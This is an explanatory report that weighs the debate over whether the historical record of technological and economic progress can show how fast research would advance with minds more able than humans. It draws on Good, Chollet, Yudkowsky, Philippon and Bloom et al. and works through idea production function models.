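# What the historical pace of human progress can and cannot show about greater intelligence

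## The question and the two opposite conclusions drawn from it

Humans have made nearly all known technology, from the plough to the computer chip, with brains of about the same size and design. A human brain has a volume of about 1,250 cubic centimetres, and Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that any evolutionary change to it over the past ten thousand years is far too small to have produced a new kind of brain. This history is the longest record of what thinking has accomplished, so people often start from it when estimating what a mind well above the human range could achieve. They have drawn two opposite conclusions from it.

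One conclusion is that a more intelligent mind would change little. On this view, knowledge grew slowly, through small additions by very many people, and such a mind would be one more contributor. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, made this argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the passages quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he says that human problem-solving ability lies mostly in shared tools such as books, mathematics and computers, and denies that brains were ever "a significant bottleneck" in the design of AI.

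The other conclusion is that a better brain would do far more. The same kind of brain that once made stone tools later made computers, without having to evolve to a larger size at each stage. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who wrote its reply to Chollet, adds that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. A machine could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software, so he expects it to advance much faster than humans have.

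The fact that human brains stayed the same does not settle the question either way. Brains that did not change cannot explain why progress was faster in one century than in another, and to that extent Chollet is right to look to tools and institutions. But brains may still have set the level around which the pace varied. A lorry with the same engine slows on hills and speeds up on the flat, and a stronger engine would make it faster on both.

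### Good's argument and the people who took it up

The modern dispute goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any accelerating improvement in AI that results from AI systems doing AI research. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

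Good's definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any person, but it leaves open how large the next improvement would be and whether later ones would shrink. In reply to B. V. Bowden, Good did guess that an ultraintelligent machine might cost about twice as much as a machine of ordinary human ability. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise in Good's argument as a "proportionality thesis", on which an increase in the intelligence of a system brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good also compared his machine with individual people. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer does not necessarily outdo the whole industry that built it, and much of the later disagreement is about that difference.

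Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts from the long record of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he describes that record as a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, and sees a weak hint of another to come. But he doubts that a single system will suddenly outpace everyone else. One reason, according to the summary of his podcast with Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), is that business firms are already "superintelligences" of a sort, and they improve slowly. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but contends that the growth rates usually forecast beyond that point lack support.

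### What the word "intelligence" refers to

These writers do not always mean the same thing by intelligence. Often they mean how well one mind learns, reasons and solves new problems. In this report, that is mental ability, written q in formulas, and it excludes whatever the mind has been taught. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the capacity to bring about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, in many different fields, without wasting computation. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game towards a win but could do nothing else, so it lacked the breadth that this definition requires.

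At other times the word refers to the power of a whole civilisation. That power rests on accumulated knowledge, meaning the skills, tools, theories and records that a population passes on and adds to. Cumulative culture is the process by which people keep learned improvements and build on them until no individual could have invented the result alone. Chollet asks his readers to picture a gifted person of ten thousand years ago who knew one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. That person might have had the same q as a gifted physicist today. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish the two meanings by calling the second "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. They observe that individual intelligence has hardly changed over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Because techne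 also varies more from person to person, they expect machines to overtake it gradually.

An argument can switch between the two meanings of "intelligence" without anyone noticing. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as essentially the question of whether the economy can. That is reasonable if intelligence means the power of a civilisation, but it doesn't establish how a higher q would affect the economy. The same switch occurs on the other side of the debate. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky remarks that someone from 1517 could not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, and he likens this to the larger gap between humans and chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had modern brains. They lacked knowledge of how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, and they could have learned it. The example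 shows how strange superior methods can look, but not how much of their superiority requires a better brain.

Speed of thought is a separate matter. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours. At that rate, a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It need not be cleverer than a human. It would reach the same conclusions sooner when they required only thought, but it would wait just as long for a crop to grow. Another option is to add more minds of the same kind. Yudkowsky suspects that this is worth less than making brains larger or faster, and that better-designed brains are worth most. He offers this ranking as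 an informal judgement, not as the result of measurement.

### How far, how fast, and whether by its own efforts

"How much could a smarter mind do?" also combines several questions. One is how far such a mind could get before reaching a ceiling. Some forecasters put that ceiling very high. Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and others speak of two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. These comparisons require a scale for measuring intelligence. Thorstad discusses a claim that machine intelligence had already grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years, and he thinks it fair to ask what notion of intelligence could make the claim both true and useful to the argument.

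How long intelligence would take to grow a thousandfold depends heavily on the growth rate one assumes. Thorstad works through some cases. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18, though nobody takes the last figure literally.

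Whether the mind could improve itself is a third matter, and it comes apart from the other two. People might build a machine far above the human level that was no good at redesigning itself. A machine that did redesign itself might stop improving almost at once. Yudkowsky borrows a quantity from nuclear physics to describe the possibilities. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it feeds itself. He lets k stand, loosely, for the return on effort that a mind puts into improving minds, and sets out three positions:

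- In the "fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain needs exponentially more work, so that an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first gain is about 6.908. Adding it to the work raises the figure to about 6.915, and further rounds barely move it.
- In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as the steady growth of the world economy suggests. AI speeds that growth up by degrees, and no single system matters much.
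- In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly enough for one system to reinvest them many times over before the rest of the world has reacted.

The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement could likewise sustain itself and still be slow, if each round had to wait for a new chip factory.

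Some sceptics think that ordinary observation already answers the question about self-improvement. *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, a post on the site Bet On It, points out that people with high IQs do not get smarter over time, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence. This is a fair objection to the idea that high ability automatically leads to higher ability. It is weaker against a machine, because engineers can alter a machine's program and hardware, while no psychologist has had that kind of access to a brain.

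### The inference, step by step

Both camps use the same four steps to draw conclusions about a more able mind from past progress.

1. Over some period, knowledge or technology grew at a measured rate.
2. A certain number of minds, working with a certain amount of effort, produced that growth.
3. The pace of progress depends on mental ability in some definite way.
4. The same dependence holds for a mind outside the range that anyone has observed, so one can read off how fast progress would be with such a mind at work.

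The measured rate of progress depends on what one counts. By Yudkowsky's figures, the world's output of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years. Economists more often use total factor productivity, the part of economic output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used, as a stand-in for the level of technology. According to numbers Yudkowsky takes from Tyler Cowen, its growth in the United States fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards. Even a single curve can be described in two ways, since growth of 2 per cent a year is steady as a percentage but adds a larger amount each year. When Chollet calls progress linear and Yudkowsky answers with a graph of world output, they are partly talking about different quantities.

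Anyone who credits the growth to minds and effort has to consider research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the research effort that produced it. If it takes twice as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate, research productivity has halved. Such a fall has at least two explanations. Yudkowsky suspects that large scientific institutions waste effort, so each new researcher lowers the average contribution. He also gives the less cynical explanation that the easy discoveries came first and the remaining ones are harder. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because either cause would have produced the same data (an identification problem). The choice matters for the forecast, because a single well-organised mind might avoid bureaucratic waste but would still face the harder problems.

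The weakest point is the assumed link between mental ability and progress. Testing it requires knowing the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more is achieved when mental ability rises and everything else stays the same. Economists use an idea production function to relate the growth of technology to research effort and the existing level of technology. It has no separate term for mental ability, q, and the effect of q is hard to estimate from history because q hardly changed. Suppose one person believes that doubling q would leave the pace of progress unchanged, another that it would double the pace, and a third that it would multiply the pace by a hundred. If q was the same in every century, all three would expect exactly the same past, so studying the curve of progress more closely cannot show who is right. The evidence has to come from cases in which ability did differ, among species,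 people or machines.

Projecting a trend beyond the observed range can mislead in either direction. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model, which Thorstad recalls, projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Periods of steady growth are no safer as a guide. In a report on explosive economic growth published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, the author considers 120 years of steady growth too little evidence to rule out a future increase, because growth had sped up so much over earlier history.

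Forecasters have two general rules for such cases, and they conflict. Hanson favours the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. This requires choosing a set of past cases for comparison, called a reference class, and Yudkowsky complains that everyone chooses a different set and gets a different answer. He relies instead on the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that a regularity seen under one set of conditions may fail when the conditions that produced it change. Lucas's example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Economists had observed it while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, and it shifted once the bank stopped trying. The curves of past progress likewise come from research done by human brains, which is a reason to doubt that they set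 a ceiling on what other minds could do, but the critique does not provide an alternative estimate.

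## How fast progress has been, and how much effort it took

Anyone projecting past progress onto a more able mind must first decide what to count as progress. World output, the number of transistors on a chip and life expectancy have all risen for generations, but some measures have grown nearly exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, and others closer to linearly, by a constant amount.

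Progress in computer chips can look either steady or explosive, depending on how it is measured. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the count grows from 1,000 to 1,024,000 in twenty years. The first two years add 1,000 transistors and the last two add 512,000, so a graph of the count bends sharply upwards. A graph of the number of doublings is a straight line that climbs by five every decade. If a program runs noticeably better only when the count doubles, its users will see steady progress, while the engineers who have to fit in all the transistors will see an explosion.

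Chess ratings have a similar property. On the standard Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A program that gained 400 points every decade would therefore improve linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thompson and colleagues (2022), cited in the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the singularity, found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess. CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, published a blog post on what would follow if designing better machines were like this. If the growth of a machine's intelligence depended on the logarithm of the intelligence it already had, its intelligence after a time T would grow like T log(T). It would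 then be about twenty times as great at T = 100 as at T = 10, compared with ten times as great under linear growth. The author acknowledges that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess in this respect.

Life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. This rise is linear too, again partly because of the scale used to measure it. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so medicine that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years to a life. If medicine cuts the risk of death by the same percentage each decade, life expectancy therefore rises by about the same number of years each decade.

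Other measures mix progress with something else. World output rises with population, even if nobody invents anything. The number of scientific papers mostly follows the number of scientists, and in the AI Podcast's *François Chollet* interview, Chollet treats it as a sign of the resources science uses. Total factor productivity is better suited to the argument because it excludes growth in labour and capital. But economists can only calculate it as a remainder, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, so it includes better management, better schooling (in some versions) and any errors in the other figures, as well as better technology.

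### Chollet's case for linear science

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argues that the resources put into science have grown exponentially while scientific understanding has grown linearly. By the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every fifty years, doubling every fifteen. Yet he does not think people understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, and he suspects that physics advanced slightly more in the fifty years before 1940 than in the fifty years after. He saw the same slow, linear progress in AI, but he made that judgement before large language models existed.

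He thinks this is because the first people in a field take the discoveries that offer the most for the least work. He illustrated this with a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time. Each has 100 points of effort and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

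Chollet concludes that progress in a field gets exponentially harder, and that exponentially growing resources roughly offset this. The simulation supports a weaker conclusion. An exponential decline would reduce the impact by the same factor each time, but the second researcher achieved 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third 79 per cent as much as the second. The decline also depends on a fixed stock of discoveries. Chollet acknowledges that with an unlimited stock, progress would be proportional to effort, and that new paradigms add to the stock, but he assumes that paradigms get harder to find in the same way. He admits that he had no data for any of this. He later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had scientists compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Such comparisons can rank discoveries, but they do not measure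 how much more one contributed than another.

He then applies the idea to an AI that does research on itself. Suppose its first discovery has a value of about K and each later one is worth less than the one before by a factor f, which is greater than 1. The total value can never exceed K/(f − 1). The AI's speed depends on that total, so it levels off while the discoveries keep shrinking, and the rate of progress falls towards zero. This follows from the assumptions, but the limit depends on f, which Chollet does not estimate. If f is 1.1, the limit is 10K. If f is 1.001, it is 1,000K, and the AI could improve enormously before it slowed down. Chollet notes that progress might look exponential at the start.

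In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky treats the economy and science differently. He thinks the claim of linear progress is plainly false for world output. For output to keep growing exponentially, every input it needed had to keep up or be replaced, and he points out that the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, likewise objects that civilisation has already gone exponential. But Yudkowsky broadly agrees with what Chollet says about recent science in his 2017 essay, that physics advanced no faster after 1950 than before and that medicine has improved linearly on nearly all its measures. Yudkowsky again mostly blames bureaucracy, though he allows that the supply of undiscovered physics may be running out. He and Chollet therefore disagree more about why recent science has progressed at this pace than about the pace itself,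 and only the cause bears on what a different kind of mind would achieve.

### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Neither of them had good measurements of scientific understanding. Economists have long series for productivity, and most of their models assume that it grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tested that assumption against the alternative that it grows by a constant amount:

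- Exponential growth: next year's productivity = this year's productivity × (1 + g)
- Additive growth: next year's productivity = this year's productivity + b

Philippon found that the additive formula worked much better for the United States after the Second World War. If productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it rose by about 0.0245 each year. That was 2.45 per cent at first, but after forty years, when productivity had roughly doubled, the same amount was about 1.2 per cent. Philippon thinks the economists who saw a slowdown that needed explaining were wrong to expect a constant percentage.

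The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a few decades, since a gentle exponential curve looks almost straight. Philippon therefore fitted both to data from 1947 to 1983, where they did about equally well, and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The exponential forecast was far too high, while the additive one was close to the actual figures. He repeated the exercise with ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The additive formula did better in every country, and the exponential formula's average errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger. Even in Taiwan, where productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, it grew in a nearly straight line.

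The disagreement is about how much one discovery helps with the next. Philippon gives the example of a microscope that leads to new molecules, which in turn improve people's health. For growth to be exponential, the new molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes, and so on in a loop. He also considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electrification, had come twenty years earlier. Productivity today would be 58 per cent higher if growth were exponential, because every later gain would have built on a higher base, and about 10 per cent higher if growth were additive. He finds the larger figure implausible. He finds it hard to imagine exponential loops outside computer manufacturing, and thinks they are almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution". An AI that improved AI research would be a loop of the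 kind he has in mind, so his findings of additive growth are not evidence about what such an AI would do.

Productivity has not followed one straight line over the whole of history. Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, each followed by larger yearly gains. Taking productivity in 1890 as 1, the United States gained 0.017 a year until 1933 and 0.057 a year afterwards. For Britain before 1914, he had to infer productivity from income per person, on assumptions he calls heroic, and he gets gains of 0.0014 a year from 1650 and 0.0058 from 1830. He links the later breaks to general-purpose technologies such as electric power, and estimates the chance of a new break at between 0.5 and 1 per cent in any year. In his combined formula, the size of the new yearly gain depends on the level productivity has already reached, so growth that adds a fixed amount each year within an era can still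 compound over several centuries. Extending the present line assumes that no further break will come, and whether one will come is close to the question that the argument about greater intelligence is meant to settle.

A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), puts the two models through a more rigorous statistical test. It starts with a 90 per cent probability for the exponential model and 10 per cent for the additive model, then updates these according to how well each model forecast American productivity ten years ahead. The additive model's probability stayed near 10 per cent until the 1970s, then rose to almost 100 per cent. Its average squared error was 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. The paper also shows why it would have been easy to mistake additive growth for exponential growth. Robert Solow, who founded modern growth accounting,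 had data for 1909 to 1949, which includes the jump around 1930, and the test can hardly separate the two models using those years alone.

The result has limits, only some of which the three economists acknowledge. They compared only two models, and they say they could not rule out others in which growth bends upwards more gently than an exponential curve. The evidence for China is ambiguous, because productivity there stagnated until about 1980 and then took off. In their text they name Ireland as the one exception among the 23 countries, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. When Philippon removed improvements in education from American productivity, the remaining gains shrank somewhat over time, so part of the straight line may be due to a rise in schooling that cannot go on for ever. In the abstract of the 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research version, Callum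 Jones and colleagues make their main claim about the United States alone and call growth there "conditionally additive".

### What it costs to keep up the pace

How fast technology grew is only half of what the inference needs. The other half is how much work it took, and the best-known attempt to measure this is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They rearrange the definition of research productivity:

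growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To count researchers across decades, they divide research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired, so a rise in salaries does not look like a rise in effort.

Chips are the clearest case because their growth rate hardly changed. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade, and effort by investment in intellectual property divided by the skilled wage. Since the 1930s, effort had risen about 23-fold while growth had slowed, so they estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of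 41, or about 5 per cent a year. The table adds the study's figures for crops, health and companies, as reported by Chicago Booth.

| What improved | Researchers needed to keep up the earlier rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, since the early 1970s | more than 18 times as many |
| Maize and soybean yields | almost 24 times |
| Cotton and wheat yields | 6 to 10 times |
| Life expectancy, since 1950 | almost 16 times |
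| Growth of about 15,000 US companies, over 30 years | 15 times |
| Productivity of the whole US economy, since the 1930s | 41 times |

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method in China and Germany and also found that research productivity had fallen. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this evidence and work by other economists, and concludes that technological improvement has taken more and more research in various fields.

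The most basic objection is to the benchmark. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* note on an early version of the paper, the commentator asks why it should be constant percentage growth. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for forty years, the number added each year grows about a millionfold. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so measured by transistors added, each researcher became some 58,000 times more productive, rather than 18 times less productive as measured by doublings. Philippon, who discusses this objection, suspects that the truth about Moore's law lies somewhere between the two benchmarks.

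Measuring growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages makes much less difference for the economy as a whole. If American productivity has grown by constant amounts since the 1930s, as Philippon finds, then yearly gains stayed the same while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity therefore fell about 23-fold, compared with 41-fold when growth is measured in percentages. Callum Jones and colleagues accordingly say that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of research productivity. In a simple additive model, more researchers should produce larger yearly gains, but they did not.

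The measure of effort is also open to question. Callum Jones and colleagues point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of the work that leads to innovations. Figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. When an inventor moves from a workshop into a company laboratory, recorded effort goes up even if nobody is inventing more. If the statistics covered only a quarter of inventive work in the 1930s and cover all of it now, the true fall in research productivity would be about tenfold instead of 41-fold. That would be a large error, but it would not eliminate the decline. Undercounting is also less likely to explain the fall in research productivity for chips, where companies have done the research in formal laboratories from the start.

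### Why more researchers achieve less apiece

The growth figures do not show what caused the decline, and the possible causes have very different implications for a mind that is more able than a human, can copy itself, or does not have to go to school.

The most pessimistic explanation is that people found the easy ideas first. This would limit any mind to some extent, because neither copying a mind nor educating it instantly makes easy discoveries available again. But how hard a problem is also depends on who is trying to solve it. Philippon mentions a model by the economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the study with Bloom, that helps to separate these two effects. Ideas arrive at random, and only the best one found so far matters. If their quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of 1,000 ideas will have a quality of about 7.5, the best of a million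 about 14.4, and the best of a billion about 21.3. Each thousandfold increase in the number of ideas adds about 6.9, so exponentially growing effort brings linear progress even if nobody wastes any of it.

Minds that are merely faster or more numerous would be subject to the same arithmetic. They would produce more ideas, but multiplying the number of ideas by a given factor would add only a fixed amount to the quality of the best one. A more able mind might instead produce better ideas on average. If its ideas were twice as good on average, the best of its first 1,000 would have a quality of about 15, slightly better than the best of a million at the human average. Nobody has shown that higher mental ability works like this, but the record of falling research productivity is compatible with either a small or a very large advantage for a more able mind.

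Duplicated work would also lower output per researcher, even if the problems were no harder. When ten laboratories race to the same result, nine add little to what is known, and this happens more often as the number of researchers grows. In principle, one could distinguish duplication from a shortage of easy ideas by cutting the number of researchers. If duplication were the cause, the output of each remaining researcher would rise, whereas a shortage of easy ideas would leave it low. Greater ability would help a mind choose neglected problems, but it would not stop rivals from choosing the same ones. Copies of a mind could reduce duplication by sharing every result at once and dividing the work, but they could also increase it if they think alike and so tend to have the same ideas.

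Longer training is the explanation that depends most on human biology. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams. In data on inventors, he found that age at first innovation, specialisation and teamwork had all increased.

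Minds that could copy what another had learned would escape much of this, because only one of them would have to learn the material, however many copies there were. Yudkowsky emphasises in the MIRI reply that every human has to start from scratch, because nobody can paste knowledge from one brain into another. A more able human would learn the material faster, but would still have to start at the beginning.

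The years spent in education alone cannot account for much of the decline. Someone who begins research at thirty instead of twenty and retires at sixty-five loses ten of forty-five working years, or 22 per cent of a career, which is tiny compared with a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues also measure effort as spending on research, which mostly leaves out the years of schooling before a first job. If the burden of knowledge explains a large part of the fall, it must do so mainly through specialisation, because each researcher understands less of a problem and needs more colleagues to solve it. A system would therefore gain more from being able to apply many fields to the same problem than from skipping school, which would help little if it could hold only one specialism at a time.

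The remaining explanation is that institutions have got worse. Yudkowsky complains about bureaucracy, and the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, whom Callum Jones and colleagues cite, argue that knowledge no longer spreads as easily from one company to another. Neither problem would arise inside a single mind, but a large population of copies would need some way of dividing money, computers and credit, and could develop bureaucracies of its own.

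But bad institutions seem unlikely to explain a decline this broad. Research productivity fell in fields such as medicine, where public money has a larger role, but also in chip-making, where companies that waste effort lose business to their competitors, and across thousands of other firms. American institutions also improved in at least one respect over the same period. Philippon cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who found that talented women and black men were kept out of the occupations that suited them in 1960. They attribute 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in labour productivity since then to the better use of talent. Growth slowed in percentage terms despite this improvement, so institutional failures would have to be large enough to offset it as well as cause the slowdown. Even a mind that avoided all those failures would still depend on human institutions whenever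 it needed a patent, a clinical trial or a new factory.

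## Adding a smarter mind to the equation for research

A standard version of the idea production function appears in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological change would bring:

growth of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, for which economists usually take total factor productivity, and its growth is the percentage by which it rises in a year. S is research effort, counted in researchers. The other three symbols are constants:

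- α sets the overall scale. It covers everything that affects research but stays the same from year to year.
- λ describes how much additional researchers contribute when they all work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 3/4, they produce only 1.68 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, an effect known as "fishing out". If β is 2.4, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce less than a fifth of the growth they did before.

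Technology grows at a steady rate only if added research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. That rate is λ g_S / β, where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. With λ at 3/4, β at 2.4 and effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year. If effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

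Only some of these numbers come from the historical record. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 4. But the record does not show how much of the fall in research productivity is due to duplication, so any estimate of β depends on the assumed value of λ. Bloom and colleagues got a β of 3.1 by assuming that λ is 1, and a β of 2.4 by assuming that it is 3/4. Both pairs of values imply long-run growth of about 1.3 per cent a year. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, growth would at first rise a hundredfold with the first pair and about 32-fold with the second.

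### A term for mental ability

S counts researchers without regard to how able they are, so a more able mind requires another term. The one below is the report's own illustration and does not come from the economists' models:

growth of A = α q^θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here q is the average mental ability of the people or machines doing the research, and θ measures the returns to that ability. If θ is 0, ability makes no difference, and if θ is 1, doubling it makes technology grow twice as fast.

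Suppose human researchers have had an average q of 100 throughout the record. With θ at 0.1, 1 and 3, q^θ is about 1.6, 100 and 1,000,000. An economist could cancel out this difference by dividing α by the same number in each case. All three equations would then give exactly the same growth in every past year, because the product of α and q^θ would be the same constant. This is the identification problem described earlier. The equations give different growth only if q changes. Doubling q would at first multiply growth by about 1.07, 2 or 8, respectively.

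The average ability of researchers may have fallen a little. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, argue that the most able people went into research first, so the average fell as the profession grew. They attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this. If λ appears to be 3/4, its true value would then be about 7/8, and declining ability would account for the difference. Estimating θ still requires a measure of the decline. If average ability fell by 1 per cent each time the number of researchers doubled, θ would have to be about 9. If it fell by 10 per cent, θ would be about 0.8.

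### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose that every researcher's ability, q, doubled overnight and then stayed the same. If β is 3, λ and θ are both 1, and effort grows by 4 per cent a year, the growth rate of technology jumps from 1.33 to 2.67 per cent a year. But the more able researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so growth falls to about 1.8 per cent after 17 years and 1.4 per cent after 50. It eventually returns to 1.33 per cent, because long-run growth, λ g_S / β, does not depend on q.

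The lasting gain is a level of technology 2^(θ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been, or 1.26 times if θ is 1. People would reach every later level about 17 years sooner.

| Returns to ability (θ) | Growth at first | Eventual level of technology | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times the old rate | 1.02 times the old path | less than 2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.26 times | about 17 |
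| 3 | 8 times | 2 times | about 52 |

A sceptic could therefore accept high returns to ability and still expect growth to return to its old rate. But the gain in the level of technology can still be very large, and most of it can come early. If q rose a thousandfold instead of doubling, with θ still at 1, technology would reach nearly eight times its starting level within ten years, which would take about 155 years at the old rate.

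### When better technology makes better minds

Ability could also keep rising as technology improves. Suppose that q = A^φ, where φ is the percentage by which ability rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. The equation becomes:

growth of A = α S^λ A^(θφ − β)

With the number of researchers fixed, growth now depends on how θφ compares with β. If θφ is smaller, growth slows, because problems get harder faster than minds get better. If the two are equal, technology grows exponentially even without new researchers. If θφ is larger, every advance makes the next one come faster, and growth accelerates.

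For humans, φ has been close to zero. This is Yudkowsky's reason for expecting machines to be different, but it does not establish how large φ would have to be for progress to accelerate. If β is 3 and θ is 1, each doubling of technology would have to make minds more than eight times as able. If θ is 3, it would only have to make them more than twice as able. If θ is 0.1, it would have to make them over a billion times as able, which rules out acceleration.

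Statements such as "twice as able" also assume a scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that people who agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence could still disagree about what numbers to give them. The two ways of measuring a chess program's progress are an example. θ therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a scale. The condition for acceleration is less sensitive to this choice. Measuring ability by q² instead of q would halve θ and double φ, but θφ would stay the same.

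### Treating AI systems as extra researchers

Most published forecasts avoid the problem by leaving out q and counting AI systems as additional researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this method to estimate the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. They assume that λ is 3/4 and β is 2.4, so technology normally grows by 1.25 per cent a year. For it to grow ten times as fast, research effort would first have to rise 21.5-fold. Effort would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to keep up with the harder problems, which adds a factor of about 29 over ten years. Together, the two factors multiply effort by about 620. They calculate that effort would have to double roughly every year if it rose smoothly instead of starting with a jump.

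They think AI could supply much more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in all. By their calculation, technology would improve about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 33-fold, or 280 years, which is still far more than a century.

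The result depends on applying the equation far outside the historical record. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, and the scenario multiplies it by ten million. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try another formula, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of effort. They choose its constants so that a small increase in effort today would have the same effect as in the original. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about thirteenfold. In the original equation, the same increase would raise growth nearly 180,000-fold before problems had time to get harder. They concede that with the logarithmic formula, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once fishing out is included. A term for mental ability would face the same uncertainty, since its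 returns could be high near the human level and much lower above it.

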